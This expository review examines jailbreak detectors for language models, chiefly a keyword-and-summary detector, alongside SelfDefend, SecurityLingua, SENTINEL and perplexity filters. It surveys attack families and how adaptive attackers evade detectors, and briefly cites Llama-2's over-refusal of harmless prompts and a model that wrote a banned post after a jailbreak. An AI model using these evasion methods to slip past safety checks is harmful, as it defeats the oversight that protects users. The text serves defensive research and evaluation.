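# Detecting jailbreaks from prompt summaries and harmful keywords, and how well attack-independent detectors withstand varied and adaptive attacks

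## Jailbreaks, detectors and how they are scored

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a large language model give help it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak detector runs alongside the model and tries to spot such a prompt, or the resulting answer, before anything harmful reaches the user. Many early detectors looked for signs of one kind of attack, which works until attackers switch to another. Others try to work out what the prompt is really asking for. In *Summary the Savior*, Rahman and Harris (2025) have a language model summarise each prompt and then classify the summary. They describe this method as attack-independent, meaning that it should work whatever trick the attacker uses. Judging that claim requires some familiarity with the tricks and with the scores that researchers report.

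Developers train a model for safety after it has learned to produce text. They show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then have people compare its answers and train it towards the ones those people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One aim is for the model to refuse requests for things like phishing emails and malware, two of the misuses that *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) lists. This training changes how likely the model is to answer a given request, but it doesn't reliably delete what the model knows, so some wording will often still get an answer.

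### Goal and framing

Most jailbreaks combine a goal, which is the harmful request itself, with a framing, which is everything the attacker puts around the request to get it answered. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example in which the goal is a guide to cheating in online exams. A model may well refuse a direct request for the guide, but it may comply if the attacker asks for a film script in which a character describes, step by step, how to get hold of the exam content, even though the script contains much the same information.

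Farzam and colleagues borrow the idea from the psychology of framing, where people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". They suppose that a model weighs the reward r of doing a task against the penalty b, and complies when ω(F)·(r − b) exceeds some threshold. The goal fixes r and b. The framing F sets only the weights ω, but that can be enough to push the total over the threshold. This is a simplification, and a network may not literally compute such a sum, but it shows why one goal can have endless jailbreaks.

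One framing can also serve many goals. Piet and colleagues, who call the framing the "exploit" and the goal the "payload", study universal jailbreaks, which are templates with a blank for any harmful request. A detector can look for either part. Farzam and colleagues built theirs to flag unusual framings, reasoning that it should then work on unfamiliar goals. Detectors that summarise the prompt take roughly the opposite approach, looking for the goal so that they should work on unfamiliar framings.

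### The attack families

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by the techniques they use. For a detector that tries to identify a prompt's goal, the most important difference between jailbreaks is whether the goal is still recognizable in the prompt.

In four of the families it usually is:

- **Impersonation and fictional scenarios** ask the model to play a character, or present the request as a story, a game or a piece of research.
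- **Privilege escalation** pretends that the user is an administrator, or that the model is running in some unrestricted mode.
- **Persuasion** uses the methods people use on each other, such as appeals to authority, urgency, flattery and plain insistence.
- **Goal-conflicting attacks** set another instruction against the safety training, for instance a demand never to refuse.

The other three can make the goal much harder to find:

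- **Cognitive overload** buries the request among distracting tasks or in a very long text, recasts it as a mathematical problem, or splits it into fragments for the model to put back together.
- **Encoding and obfuscation** changes the surface of the text through misspellings, codes, unusual scripts or translation into languages that safety training covers badly.
- **Data poisoning** (in this taxonomy the word refers to the conversation, not to training data) plants false premises or examples of compliance, or escalates slowly over several turns, so that no single message has to contain the whole goal.

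The division into families is rough. Giarrusso and colleagues also class optimised suffixes as encoding and obfuscation, even though these leave the request itself in plain words. An optimised suffix is a string of odd characters that a search program finds and the attacker adds to the end of a request. Attackers also often combine techniques from different families.

To see the families in use, the same group had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, for two hours each. Of 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for conversations that used encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for those that used data poisoning, compared with 6.4% when students simply asked. Framing clearly helped, but these rates don't support a ranking of the techniques, because most conversations combined several and there was only one target model.

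### Where a detector can sit

A detector can check the prompt before it reaches the target model, monitor the model while it runs, or check the answer afterwards. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of such detectors, describes the drawbacks of each approach.

Checking the prompt first is usually fast, and the target model spends no time on blocked prompts, but the detector has to predict what answer a prompt would lead to. Detectors inside the model use its internal activations or gradients, which outsiders can't access in a closed commercial model. A check on the output has the most information because it can examine the answer itself for harmful text, but it has to wait for that answer. Wang and colleagues tested the moderation model WildGuard on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It wrongly flagged more than 10% of them when given the prompt alone and under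 5% when also given the answer.

### Attack success rate, false positives and the judge

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that end in a harmful answer. With a detector in front of the target model, an attack succeeds only if the detector lets the prompt through and the model then gives the harmful answer. The rate can therefore be low because the detector blocks the prompts or because the model refuses them. In some of the best-looking results in this field, the detector contributes little because the target model would have refused anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the share of attack prompts that the detector lets through, whatever the model does next.

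With thousands of answers to score, another program, called the judge, normally decides which ones are harmful, and the choice of judge matters a great deal. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. A judge that matched set phrases agreed with the experts only 56.0% of the time and labelled 64.2% of the harmless cases harmful. Llama Guard, an early moderation model, instead missed 60.9% of the harmful cases. The best judge, Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, agreed with the experts in 90.7% of cases, not far below the experts' rate of agreement with each other, about 95%.

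Judges also differ in how strict they are, which makes attack success rates hard to compare across studies. Wang and colleagues, for example, have GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 and count only a 5 as a successful attack.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a detector flags. It has to be very low because most traffic is harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and a thousand of them are jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags about 10,000 harmless prompts, ten for every jailbreak it could catch. Piet and colleagues therefore report their main result at a rate of 0.1%.

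This number also depends on the test material. None of the detectors Wang and colleagues tested flagged more than 8.3% of a set of ordinary instructions, but one flagged 22.1% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### JailbreakBench and its four attacks

Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench so that researchers could test on the same material. It pairs each of 100 harmful behaviours, in ten categories, with a harmless one on the same topic. One pair consists of a request for a business model for a fake charity and a request for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. The harmless requests are meant to expose detectors that merely react to alarming words. The benchmark also stores the prompts that attacks produced, along with the responses, so that anyone can run the prompts again.

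The first collection came from four attacks:

- **PAIR** has a second language model rewrite the request again and again, using the target model's replies as feedback. The results are fluent prose.
- **GCG** uses the target model's gradients to search for a suffix that makes it comply. The suffix usually looks like gibberish.
- **JB-Chat** is a single hand-written role-play template, the most popular one from JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded jailbreaks and voted on them.
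- **Random search** combines a hand-made template with a suffix that it improves by trial and error.

Chao and colleagues measured these success rates without any detector:

| Attack | What the attacker needs to see | Average queries on Vicuna | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Replies | 34 | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | Model weights | 256,000 | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
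| JB-Chat | Nothing | Not counted | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random search | Probabilities of next words | 2 | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The GCG attacks on the two GPT models reused suffixes found on Vicuna, an open chat model. The figure of 2 queries for random search excludes the work of preparing the template and a good starting suffix.

In the Llama-2 column, PAIR and JB-Chat never succeed even without a detector, so a 0% success rate with one is no evidence that the detector works. Llama-2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless partners, which suggests that part of its resistance was overcaution.

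These figures come from old models and are out of date. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 single-turn jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, on six current open models. Four models refused every one, and the other two complied with 24 and 56. When the attackers spread the request over four turns, with a conversation monitor in place, all six models complied in some conversations, from 5% for OLMo-3.1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

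### Perplexity filtering, an attack-specific detector

Perplexity filtering shows what it means for a detector to depend on the attack. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means that, on average, the next token was as hard to predict as a pick from 1,000 equally likely options. Ordinary prose scores far lower. GCG's suffixes often score higher, so the filter sets a threshold and blocks whatever exceeds it.

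Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that this filter caught every prompt from the GCG optimiser, the attack it was made for. It also passed all the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, an older test set, because they were written in good English and the filter does not check for harm.

On JailbreakBench, the filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3%. PAIR stayed at 69% and JB-Chat at 90%, while random search went from 89% to 88%. Chao and colleagues conclude that the filter is effective only against GCG. Their result for PAIR on GPT-3.5 fits badly with that conclusion, since its success rate fell from 71% to 17% with the filter. But Wang and colleagues found the same general pattern when they tested nine attacks on Llama-3-8B. The filter let through 62% of GCG's prompts and all of the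 prompts from the other eight attacks. The average attack success rate was 23.7% without the filter and 23.9% with it.

Pratap and colleagues got a starker result, with no detections in 3,000 records. Those records cover only 100 prompts, each scored at five thresholds for each of six models, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would be. The average attack success rate was still lower with the filter than without it (11.5% against 13.3%), and for one model it fell from 24% to 11%. The filter can't have caused these drops, because it flagged nothing. The most likely explanation is variation between runs, in which case small differences in attack success rate are highly suspect.

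*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google found the same limits when it tested a perplexity filter against hostile instructions hidden in emails that a model reads for its user. The filter did extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. It also risks false positives, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

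### Fixed, held-out and adaptive tests

A good score is stronger evidence if the attack prompts were adapted to the detector. The easiest test uses a fixed attack set, which researchers collect beforehand and don't change in response to the detector. JailbreakBench's stored prompts are a fixed set, including the JB-Chat template and the prompts from PAIR. PAIR adapts its prompts to the target model while it runs, but they don't change once stored. Chao and colleagues tested their defences by replaying prompts that had worked on the unprotected models, and they point out that this gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

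A fixed set of jailbreaks is more informative when a detector fails on it than when it passes. Pratap and colleagues defend their use of one on these grounds, arguing that if a defence can't stop jailbreaks that are already public, no one should claim it is strong against cleverer ones.

A detector may also do well on a fixed set because it trained on very similar prompts. Held-out tests address this by keeping an attack family, a dataset or a time period out of the training data. Piet and colleagues, for example, train a detector on the first month of a dated collection and test it on the months that follow. Such tests give better evidence of how a detector will handle new attacks. But the people who wrote those later jailbreaks weren't trying to beat this detector, and Piet and colleagues state that they assume an attacker who doesn't know about it or doesn't try to evade it.

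An adaptive attacker knows of the detector, or can at least query it, and changes its prompts until they get past. Its success rate depends on what it can see and how many attempts it has, so a reported rate means little without those two details. Jain and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the perplexity filter, giving the attacker full access and letting it optimise for both low perplexity and a harmful answer. The filter had previously caught every GCG prompt, but in one setting it missed almost all of the adapted ones. A version that scored the prompt in short stretches, so that a long ordinary text couldn't mask a strange passage, was harder to get past reliably.

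## How a detector reads a prompt through keywords and a summary

Summary the Savior, the detector that Rahman and Harris built, runs four steps before the target model receives anything:

1. A language model lists the harmful keywords in the prompt.
2. Another language model uses the prompt and the keywords to write a security-aware summary, which is a short restatement that brings out and judges anything harmful.
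3. A classifier labels the summary harmful, harmless or ambiguous.
4. The system blocks the prompt, passes it on, or passes it on with a caution.

Ordinary summaries are simpler but tend to blur details, which may include the harmful request. Rahman and Harris show a prompt that disguises a request for adult content as a coding task. An ordinary summary lost the important part, and Llama Guard, which classified the prompt directly, didn't flag it. The keywords and extra instructions are meant to keep the harmful part in the summary and leave out the framing.

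### The keyword extractor

The extractor is a version of Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023. Rahman and Harris had GPT-4 list the harmful keywords in 155,000 prompts, then fine-tuned the small model on 80% of these examples and kept the rest for evaluation. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

The extractor receives the prompt X and an instruction Cᵢ to find harmful keywords. It generates a list K of T keywords, k₁ to k_T, with probability

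P(K | X) = ∏ₜ P(kₜ | k₁, …, kₜ₋₁, X, Cᵢ).

In words, the probability of the whole list is the product of the probabilities of its items, each one given the prompt, the instruction and the items already on the list. If the first keyword has a probability of 0.8, and the second has a probability of 0.5 once the first is there, that two-item list has a probability of 0.4. (A real model generates tokens, and one keyword may take several, but the product works the same way.)

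This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any text a language model generates, not only harmful keywords. Any ability the extractor has to identify harmful words comes from its training and its instruction.

Rahman and Harris also turn off random sampling, so the model always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt should therefore always produce the same keywords and, in the next step, the same summary. This makes the detector predictable, but a prompt that gets past it once should also get past it every time.

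A simpler design would use a fixed list of words. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (Muhaimin and Mastorakis, 2025) uses a list of 550 words, including "bomb", "suicide" and "revenge", compiled from a collection of harmful prompts. Any prompt that contains one of these words gets further checks, even a student's question about revenge in *Hamlet*. A model that generates its own keywords can take context into account and pick out phrases that aren't on any list, but it can also miss harmful phrases or produce keywords that aren't in the prompt.

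### The security-aware summariser

The summariser is another fine-tuned Llama-2 7B. It generates a summary Y, token by token, with probability

P(Y | X, Cₖ, C_q, Cᵢ) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X, Cₖ, C_q, Cᵢ).

The summary formula has the same form as the keyword formula, with more terms to the right of the bar. X is the full prompt, Cᵢ is now an instruction to summarise it, and Cₖ is the list of harmful keywords. Rahman and Harris add some fixed "oracle" keywords, such as "inappropriate", "illegal" and "adult", which direct the summariser to these aspects even if the extractor found nothing. The whole system therefore may not fail when the extractor misses a keyword.

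The last input, C_q, is a query asking the model which of the three classes the prompt belongs to and why. The summary therefore contains a classification and an argument for it, unlike a neutral abstract.

The model writes its summary before its verdict, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a summary that starts by describing something illegal makes a verdict of "harmful" more likely. Rahman and Harris count this as a strength because the model can work through the prompt before judging it. But a misreading in the summary's first sentence will influence the verdict in the same way.

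Llama-3.1 70B, a model ten times the size, wrote the reference summaries for training. Rahman and Harris used 90,000 examples, 90% for training and 10% for evaluation, and held out another 24,000 for a final test. The prompts come from eight public collections and include jailbreaks that people had shared online, plain harmful requests, ordinary instructions, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

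The summariser must be trained on harmless material as well as attacks. According to *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), which describes an earlier summariser, one trained only on attacks will turn every prompt, including innocent ones, into a harmful request.

Llama-3.1 70B also supplied the class labels, and Rahman and Harris acknowledge the lack of human involvement as a limitation. A high score on the 24,000 held-out examples therefore shows that the small models agree with the large one, whose labels may be wrong.

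Another problem is that one of the eight data collections, JailbreakBench, also supplies the attacks for the detector's main test. Rahman and Harris describe the attack prompts separately, which suggests that they trained the detector on the benchmark's plain requests and not on the jailbreaks built around them. Even so, the training data may have included the goals that the detector has to find in the test.

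### The classifier and the caution

The third step uses a crude method called a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs in the summary and discards the order. The counts form a long list x of numbers, most of them zero. A support vector machine, a standard method that predates large language models, then uses x to assign the label.

In its simplest form, a support vector machine gives each word a weight and separates two classes by the sign of w·x + b. Training chooses the w and b that make the gap between the classes as wide as possible. A three-class version usually combines several of these two-way decisions.

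Word counts can work on these summaries because the summaries already state a verdict. A classifier that gave large weights to "harmful", "harmless" and "ambiguous" would probably classify most of them correctly. Word counts would probably work badly on raw jailbreaks, where the framing can add hundreds of innocent words. Rahman and Harris, who tried eleven classifiers, including recurrent neural networks, also say that the rich summaries make classification easier.

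The label settles what happens to the prompt. The system blocks it if the label is harmful and passes it on unchanged if the label is harmless. If the label is ambiguous, it adds a caution C_c, and the target model generates its answer S with probability

P(S | X, C_c) = ∏ₜ P(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, X, C_c).

The formula describes ordinary text generation with one more piece of text in the input, so it doesn't guarantee that S, which Rahman and Harris call the "safe output", is safe. The target model still receives the original prompt X, including its framing, and the caution helps only as far as the model follows it.

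### One prompt through all four steps

As an example of an ambiguous prompt, Rahman and Harris describe a writer who asks for a convincing story about drug dealing in which the antagonist never gets caught. They don't print the prompt's keywords or summary, so the ones below are made up to show how the steps fit together.

1. **Keywords.** The extractor might list "drug dealing" and "does not get caught".
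2. **Summary.** The summariser might write: "The user, who claims to be a writer, wants a story in which a drug dealer escapes the police. Drug dealing is illegal, but the request is for fiction and does not ask for instructions. The prompt is ambiguous."
3. **Label.** In the word counts, "illegal" pulls towards harmful and "fiction" towards harmless, while "ambiguous" appears in the verdict. The support vector machine labels the summary ambiguous.
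4. **Action.** The target model receives the writer's original request together with a caution. Ideally it writes the story and leaves out anything that would help a real dealer.

If the writer also wanted the story to include a working recipe for the drug, the summary should mention the recipe and the label should change to harmful, even though the request is still for fiction. The design relies on the summariser capturing such differences, because the classifier receives only the summary.

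### The success rate of an attack on the whole system

Because the system can do three things with a prompt, the share of attacks it labels harmful doesn't tell us how many succeed. For a set of attack prompts, let

- h, a and n be the shares that the detector labels harmful, ambiguous and harmless, so that h + a + n = 1;
- sₙ be the success rate among the prompts labelled harmless, which reach the target model without a caution;
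- sₐ be the success rate among the prompts labelled ambiguous, which reach it with one.

A blocked prompt can't succeed, so the harmful group contributes nothing. Adding up the other two gives

attack success rate = n·sₙ + a·sₐ.

Suppose the detector labels 70 out of 100 attacks harmful, 20 ambiguous and 10 harmless. The harmful ones are blocked, and the ambiguous ones get a caution. If half of the attacks labeled harmless succeed, and a quarter of those labeled ambiguous, the overall success rate is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 10%. Blocking the ambiguous prompts too would lower the rate to 5%, but would also block any harmless prompts labeled ambiguous.

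The formula can also be used to check published results. For PAIR attacks on Vicuna, Rahman and Harris report an overall success rate of 22% and attribute all of these successes to the ambiguous label, so n·sₙ is zero. In a separate test, 29% of the ambiguous prompts succeed with a caution. This makes a equal to 0.22/0.29, so the detector must have labelled about 76% of the attacks ambiguous.

That doesn't fit the rest of the paper. Rahman and Harris write that the 22% were the attacks labelled ambiguous, which would mean the caution failed every time, not 29% of the time. They also report that every ambiguous prompt succeeded without a caution. If 76% of the attacks were ambiguous, at least 76% should have succeeded against the unprotected model, but they report 69%.

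This last gap may be due to the use of different judges, since Llama-3 70B scored the attacks on the unprotected model and Llama Guard scored those on the protected one. The first discrepancy is harder to attribute to the judges. I would treat the 22% as a rough figure.

### Other uses of a summary

Rahman and Harris overstate their novelty when they say they are the first to observe that summaries can help defend against jailbreaks. The summariser in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, from January 2024, extracts the core request from a persuasive prompt. *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) follows the same basic sequence as Rahman and Harris's method, summarising disguised prompts for image generators and then classifying the summaries. Their narrower claim, to be the first to use keyword-based summaries of prompts for this purpose, is easier to defend.

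The January 2024 system gives the summary to the target model rather than to a classifier. The summary replaces the original prompt, in the hope that the model will refuse the request once the persuasion is gone.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also feeds rewritten prompts to the target model. It makes several altered copies of the prompt, for example by summarising, paraphrasing or translating it, and combines the results.

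This approach falls short because a faithful rewrite keeps the harmful request. When Pratap and colleagues tested semantic smoothing, the average attack success rate was 16.0%, slightly above the 13.3% without it, so there was no sign of protection. They suggest that a paraphrase may occasionally help the attacker by producing a wording that the model hasn't learned to refuse.

Summary the Savior avoids this problem because it uses the summary only as evidence about the prompt. A summary that faithfully restates a harmful request therefore helps the classifier detect it.

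The word "summarization" in a paper's title can also refer to summarising something other than the prompt. Muhaimin and Mastorakis summarise research papers about attacks and give those summaries to the model as background. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) summarises passages from trusted documents and never shows the summariser the user's question.

### SelfDefend: quote the harmful part, or state the intent

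*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model's answer as the verdict, instead of a separate classifier. The model receives the user's prompt inside a set of instructions, which comes in two versions.

The direct version asks the model to quote a part of the prompt that violates its safety policies or shows an intention to jailbreak. If there is no such part, the model should answer "No".

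The intent version starts with a one-sentence summary of what the user really wants. The model then judges this summary and either quotes the violating part or answers "No". The instructions include two worked examples, one about getting into someone's private data and one about learning to cook.

The direct version, which quotes the harmful request, works when that request appears in the prompt in plain words, as in most role-play jailbreaks. But some attacks break the request into pieces and replace the telling words with harmless ones, so there may be nothing incriminating to quote. Against one such attack on GPT-3.5, a detector trained on the direct version missed 78% of prompts, while one trained on the intent version missed 18%.

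The choice also depends on the model doing the detecting. Before special training, GPT-4 did better with the direct version and GPT-3.5 with the intent version. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the direct version relies more on the model's ability to recognise harm, while the intent version guides a weaker model through the reasoning.

Summary the Savior has to generate a list and a summary before the target model can start, whereas SelfDefend starts its detector and the target model at the same time. SelfDefend holds back the target model's answer until the detector outputs "No". If the detector quotes something harmful instead, the user gets a refusal that includes the quoted words. Since "No" is a very short answer, ordinary users hardly wait. With the trained detectors, the average extra delay for normal prompts was at most 0.01 seconds. Rahman and Harris report no timings.

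Those trained detectors are versions of Llama-2 7B, the small model that Rahman and Harris also use. Wang, Wu and colleagues took the opening messages of 38,961 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from AI assistants. They had GPT-4 process each message under both sets of instructions, then used its answers to train the two detectors.

The conversations date from 2022, before the jailbreak collections used in the tests, and Wang, Wu and colleagues state that the conversations don't overlap with three of these collections. If such a detector catches later jailbreaks, prior exposure to those prompts is a less likely explanation than it is for Summary the Savior.

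SelfDefend has no ambiguous class, so the formula above reduces to n·sₙ. Its results also show why sₙ has to be measured on the prompts that get past the detector, not on attacks in general. In a test with hand-written jailbreaks, 26.2% got past the direct detector and 25.6% succeeded against an unprotected GPT-3.5. If the two outcomes were independent, about 6.7% of the prompts would do both. In fact, 11.1% did, which is 42% of the prompts the detector missed. Because this is higher than the 25.6% success rate across all the prompts, multiplying the two overall rates underestimates how many attacks would get through the combination.

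### SecurityLingua: delete words until the request is left

A model that writes a summary can add things the user never said. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by only deleting words from the prompt. It adapts prompt compression, which shortens prompts so that they take less compute to process, by training the compressor to keep the words that reveal the user's intent.

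For each word xᵢ, a small network computes a list of numbers hᵢ that represents the word in its context. A final layer turns these into two probabilities, one for keeping the word and one for discarding it:

p(xᵢ) = softmax(W·hᵢ + b).

The softmax function makes the two probabilities positive and scales them to add up to 1. The system keeps every word whose probability of being kept is above 0.5. These words, in their original order, are the extracted intention.

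In one example, the user asks the model to play a character in a dystopian detective novel who trades in forbidden goods and never turns down a mission. The compressor keeps only "devise a theoretical plan for selling these illegal goods online".

A compressor that only deletes words can keep or discard the words of a coded request, but it can't translate them. If a prompt only hints at its goal, there may be no set of words in it that states the goal. SelfDefend's intent version can try to put such a goal into words, but it may get it wrong.

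SecurityLingua also never blocks a prompt, and relies on the target model's safety training to refuse harmful requests. It adds the extracted intention to the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) as a sentence beginning "The user wants you to", and leaves the original prompt unchanged. In the formula, every prompt therefore falls into a group like the ambiguous one, and the attack success rate is the rate at which attacks succeed against the target model with the extra sentence in place. A target model with weak safety training might answer a harmful request even when that sentence describes it accurately.

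Li and colleagues trained the compressor on 221,000 examples, a little over half of them harmless. A language model created some examples by shortening a long prompt to its intention and others by padding out a short request. GPT-4o refused to process more than 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so the researchers sent the rejected prompts to Mistral-Large and then, for the last 0.7%, to a model without safety training.

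The language models that wrote these examples changed and reordered words instead of only deleting them, so Li and colleagues had to match each shortened version back to the original to decide which words counted as kept. They then threw out the 5% of examples with the largest share of new words, and the 10% where the matching looked least reliable. The compressor trained on the remaining examples can't add new words.

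The advantage is speed. The compressor doesn't generate text, and a single pass over the prompt takes about 25 milliseconds.

### SENTINEL: compare the prompt with the answer

All of these systems try to work out the goal from the prompt alone. In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SENTINEL, which instead waits for the target model to start answering. They reason that a successful jailbreak has to make the model answer the harmful request, however elaborate the framing, so the parts of the prompt that most resemble the answer are likely to contain the goal.

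The system first splits both the prompt and the answer generated so far into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. It represents each window by the average of the target model's internal activations for those tokens. It can then measure the distance between any two windows, where a small distance means they are similar in meaning.

Next it looks for two sets of weights, p for the windows in the prompt and q for those in the answer. The weights in each set are never negative and add up to 1. The system chooses them to minimise

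pᵀD_xy q − α(pᵀD_xx p + qᵀD_yy q).

Here D_xy contains the distances between prompt windows and answer windows, D_xx those within the prompt, and D_yy those within the answer. The first term is the average distance between a prompt window drawn from p and an answer window drawn from q. Minimizing this term puts the weight on passages that match.

On its own, though, the first term would put all the weight on the closest pair of windows, which may be too short to make sense. The second term rewards spreading the weight over windows with different meanings. The number α sets the balance between the two terms, and Chen and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best.

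Each token then gets a score, the average weight of the windows that contain it. The system deletes low-scoring tokens at five cut-offs, which gives five shortened texts made of pieces of both the prompt and the answer. It keeps the two texts that differ most.

SENTINEL scores these texts using the target model's refusal direction, which is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. If h is the model's activation for a shortened text and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the harmfulness score is h·r. A high score means the model represents the text much as it represents requests it has learned to refuse.

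The system averages the two scores and blocks the answer if the result is more than two standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts. If the scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve, the system will block answers to about 2.5% of those prompts.

SENTINEL repeats the check every 10 tokens, up to 10 times, so it covers roughly the first 100 tokens of an answer. It would miss harmful material that only appears later, unless the opening had already revealed the goal. It also reads the model's activations, so it doesn't suit closed commercial models, whereas SelfDefend and SecurityLingua work with any model that accepts text.

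In return, SENTINEL avoids the risk that comes with asking a language model what the user wants, which is that the jailbreak may take over that model too. Chen and colleagues show this with Intention Analysis, an earlier method in which the target model states the user's intention before it answers. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a post against masks and vaccines, and the model was supposed to state only the prompt's intention in the first round. It stated the intention, but then followed the jailbreak's instructions and wrote the post. It refused in the second round, after it had already written the harmful text.

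Training may make this less likely. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, fine-tune the target model on 100 adversarial prompts and 500 harmless ones to write out the intention behind a request before every answer. The stated intention doesn't say whether the request is harmful, because they worried that a wrong verdict at that point would lead the model to refuse a harmless request.

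Rahman and Harris did the opposite and asked for a class inside the summary. Their summariser is also specially trained, but it's still a language model that processes the attacker's full text, and a jailbreak that changed its verdict would probably change the classifier's label as well.

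## The argument for attack independence, and what theory says against it

Calling a detector "attack-independent" can mean at least four things:

1. The detector uses no cue that belongs to one kind of attack.
2. Its developers trained it without examples of attacks.
3. It stays accurate on attack families that were absent from its training data.
4. It stays accurate when attackers know about it and adapt their prompts.

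Anyone can check the claims about cues and training by looking at how the detector was built. The claims about unseen families and adaptive attackers are predictions, which only tests can support. A detector can easily meet the first two claims and fail the other two. A list of banned words, for example, uses no attack-specific cue and needs no attack examples, but a paraphrase gets past it. The claim about adaptive attackers is the hardest of the four to meet, because these attackers can switch to a family the developers never thought of.

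Rahman and Harris write that Summary the Savior is "not dependent on any attack". They also criticise earlier defences for doing badly on novel attacks, so they seem to be claiming both that it doesn't rely on attack-specific cues and that it is accurate on unseen attack families. They don't claim to have trained without attacks, and they couldn't, because their data include DAN, which contains jailbreaks that people shared online, and GPTFuzzer, which contains jailbreaks that a program generated. They don't discuss adaptive attackers.

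The design supports the claim about cues, since the instructions call for harmful keywords and a verdict and don't mention suffixes or role-play. But a fine-tuned model can learn cues that aren't in its instructions. If a persona appears mostly in prompts labelled harmful, the summariser may learn to write "harmful" whenever that persona appears. Rahman and Harris also didn't withhold any whole attack family from training. Their JB-Chat test, for instance, uses a role-play template, and role-play is common in the DAN collection.

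### The argument and its premises

The best-known argument for attack independence comes from the first paper on SelfDefend, *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024). Wu, Wang and colleagues observe that every jailbreak must eventually include a harmful prompt, such as "how to make a bomb", whatever strategy surrounds it. Existing language models can recognise such prompts, so a detector that looks for them should work against every strategy.

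Their evidence was limited to one example from each of three attack categories and one harmless sentence repeated five times. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got everything right. In the full paper four months later, Wang, Wu and colleagues wrote only that "many" attacks contain explicit harmful instructions, and acknowledged that indirect attacks may not.

A better reason to take the argument seriously is that the target model has to work out what the attacker wants in order to provide it. An attacker who hides the goal completely therefore gets no useful answer. If the target can work out the goal from the prompt, an equally capable detector given the same text should be able to as well.

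To get from there to a detector that catches every jailbreak takes four premises:

1. The goal is in the prompt.
2. The reader (the language model that restates the prompt) recovers the goal.
3. Once the reader has stated the goal, the classifier labels it correctly.
4. The prompt can't steer the reader into misreporting the goal.

Suppose each of the four premises holds for 95% of jailbreaks, independently of the others. All four then hold for about 81% of jailbreaks (0.95⁴), and the other 19% may get past the detector. To catch 95% overall, each premise would have to hold for about 98.7% of jailbreaks.

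Whether the four kinds of failure are independent matters less here than whether the attacker can try repeatedly. The detector would catch 80% of attacks if the failures never coincided and 95% if they always did. An attacker who tries five different prompts, each with an independent 18.5% chance of getting past the detector, will get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.815⁵ ≈ 64%, though the target model may still refuse that prompt.

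### Testing the premises against the attack families

The goal is usually recognisable in four of the seven attack families, including role-play and persuasion, and in plain requests with an optimised suffix. These account for many jailbreaks, and the argument for attack independence is strongest for them.

Other attacks give the target model only enough information to infer the goal. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested two of these. DrAttack breaks a request into pieces, and Puzzler gives clues to a request that it never states. The premise still holds in a weaker form, because the prompt contains the information, but a detector has to do more than find a harmful sentence.

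Attacks that escalate over a conversation are harder to reconcile with the premise, because no single message has to contain the whole goal. The premise is then false for a detector that checks one message at a time, but may hold for one that checks the whole conversation. Rahman and Harris define their task as classifying a single prompt.

A detector that reads a whole conversation may still miss an attack split across several. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes "mosaic prompts", where a user requests harmless parts in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. Its example is ransomware, whose individual functions can all have ordinary uses. The target model never infers the goal in this case, so the argument that a detector could infer whatever the target does doesn't help. Wu and colleagues also concede that their text-based design can't handle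 attacks made only of images or sounds.

The reader's capability strongly affects whether it recovers a goal that is present. Encoding is the obvious difficulty. Wu and colleagues tried several encodings, and the GPT models decoded the text either directly or by running code, which a small detector may not be able to do. *DecipherGuard* (2025) attributes the success of obfuscation to guardrail safety training that covers too few languages.

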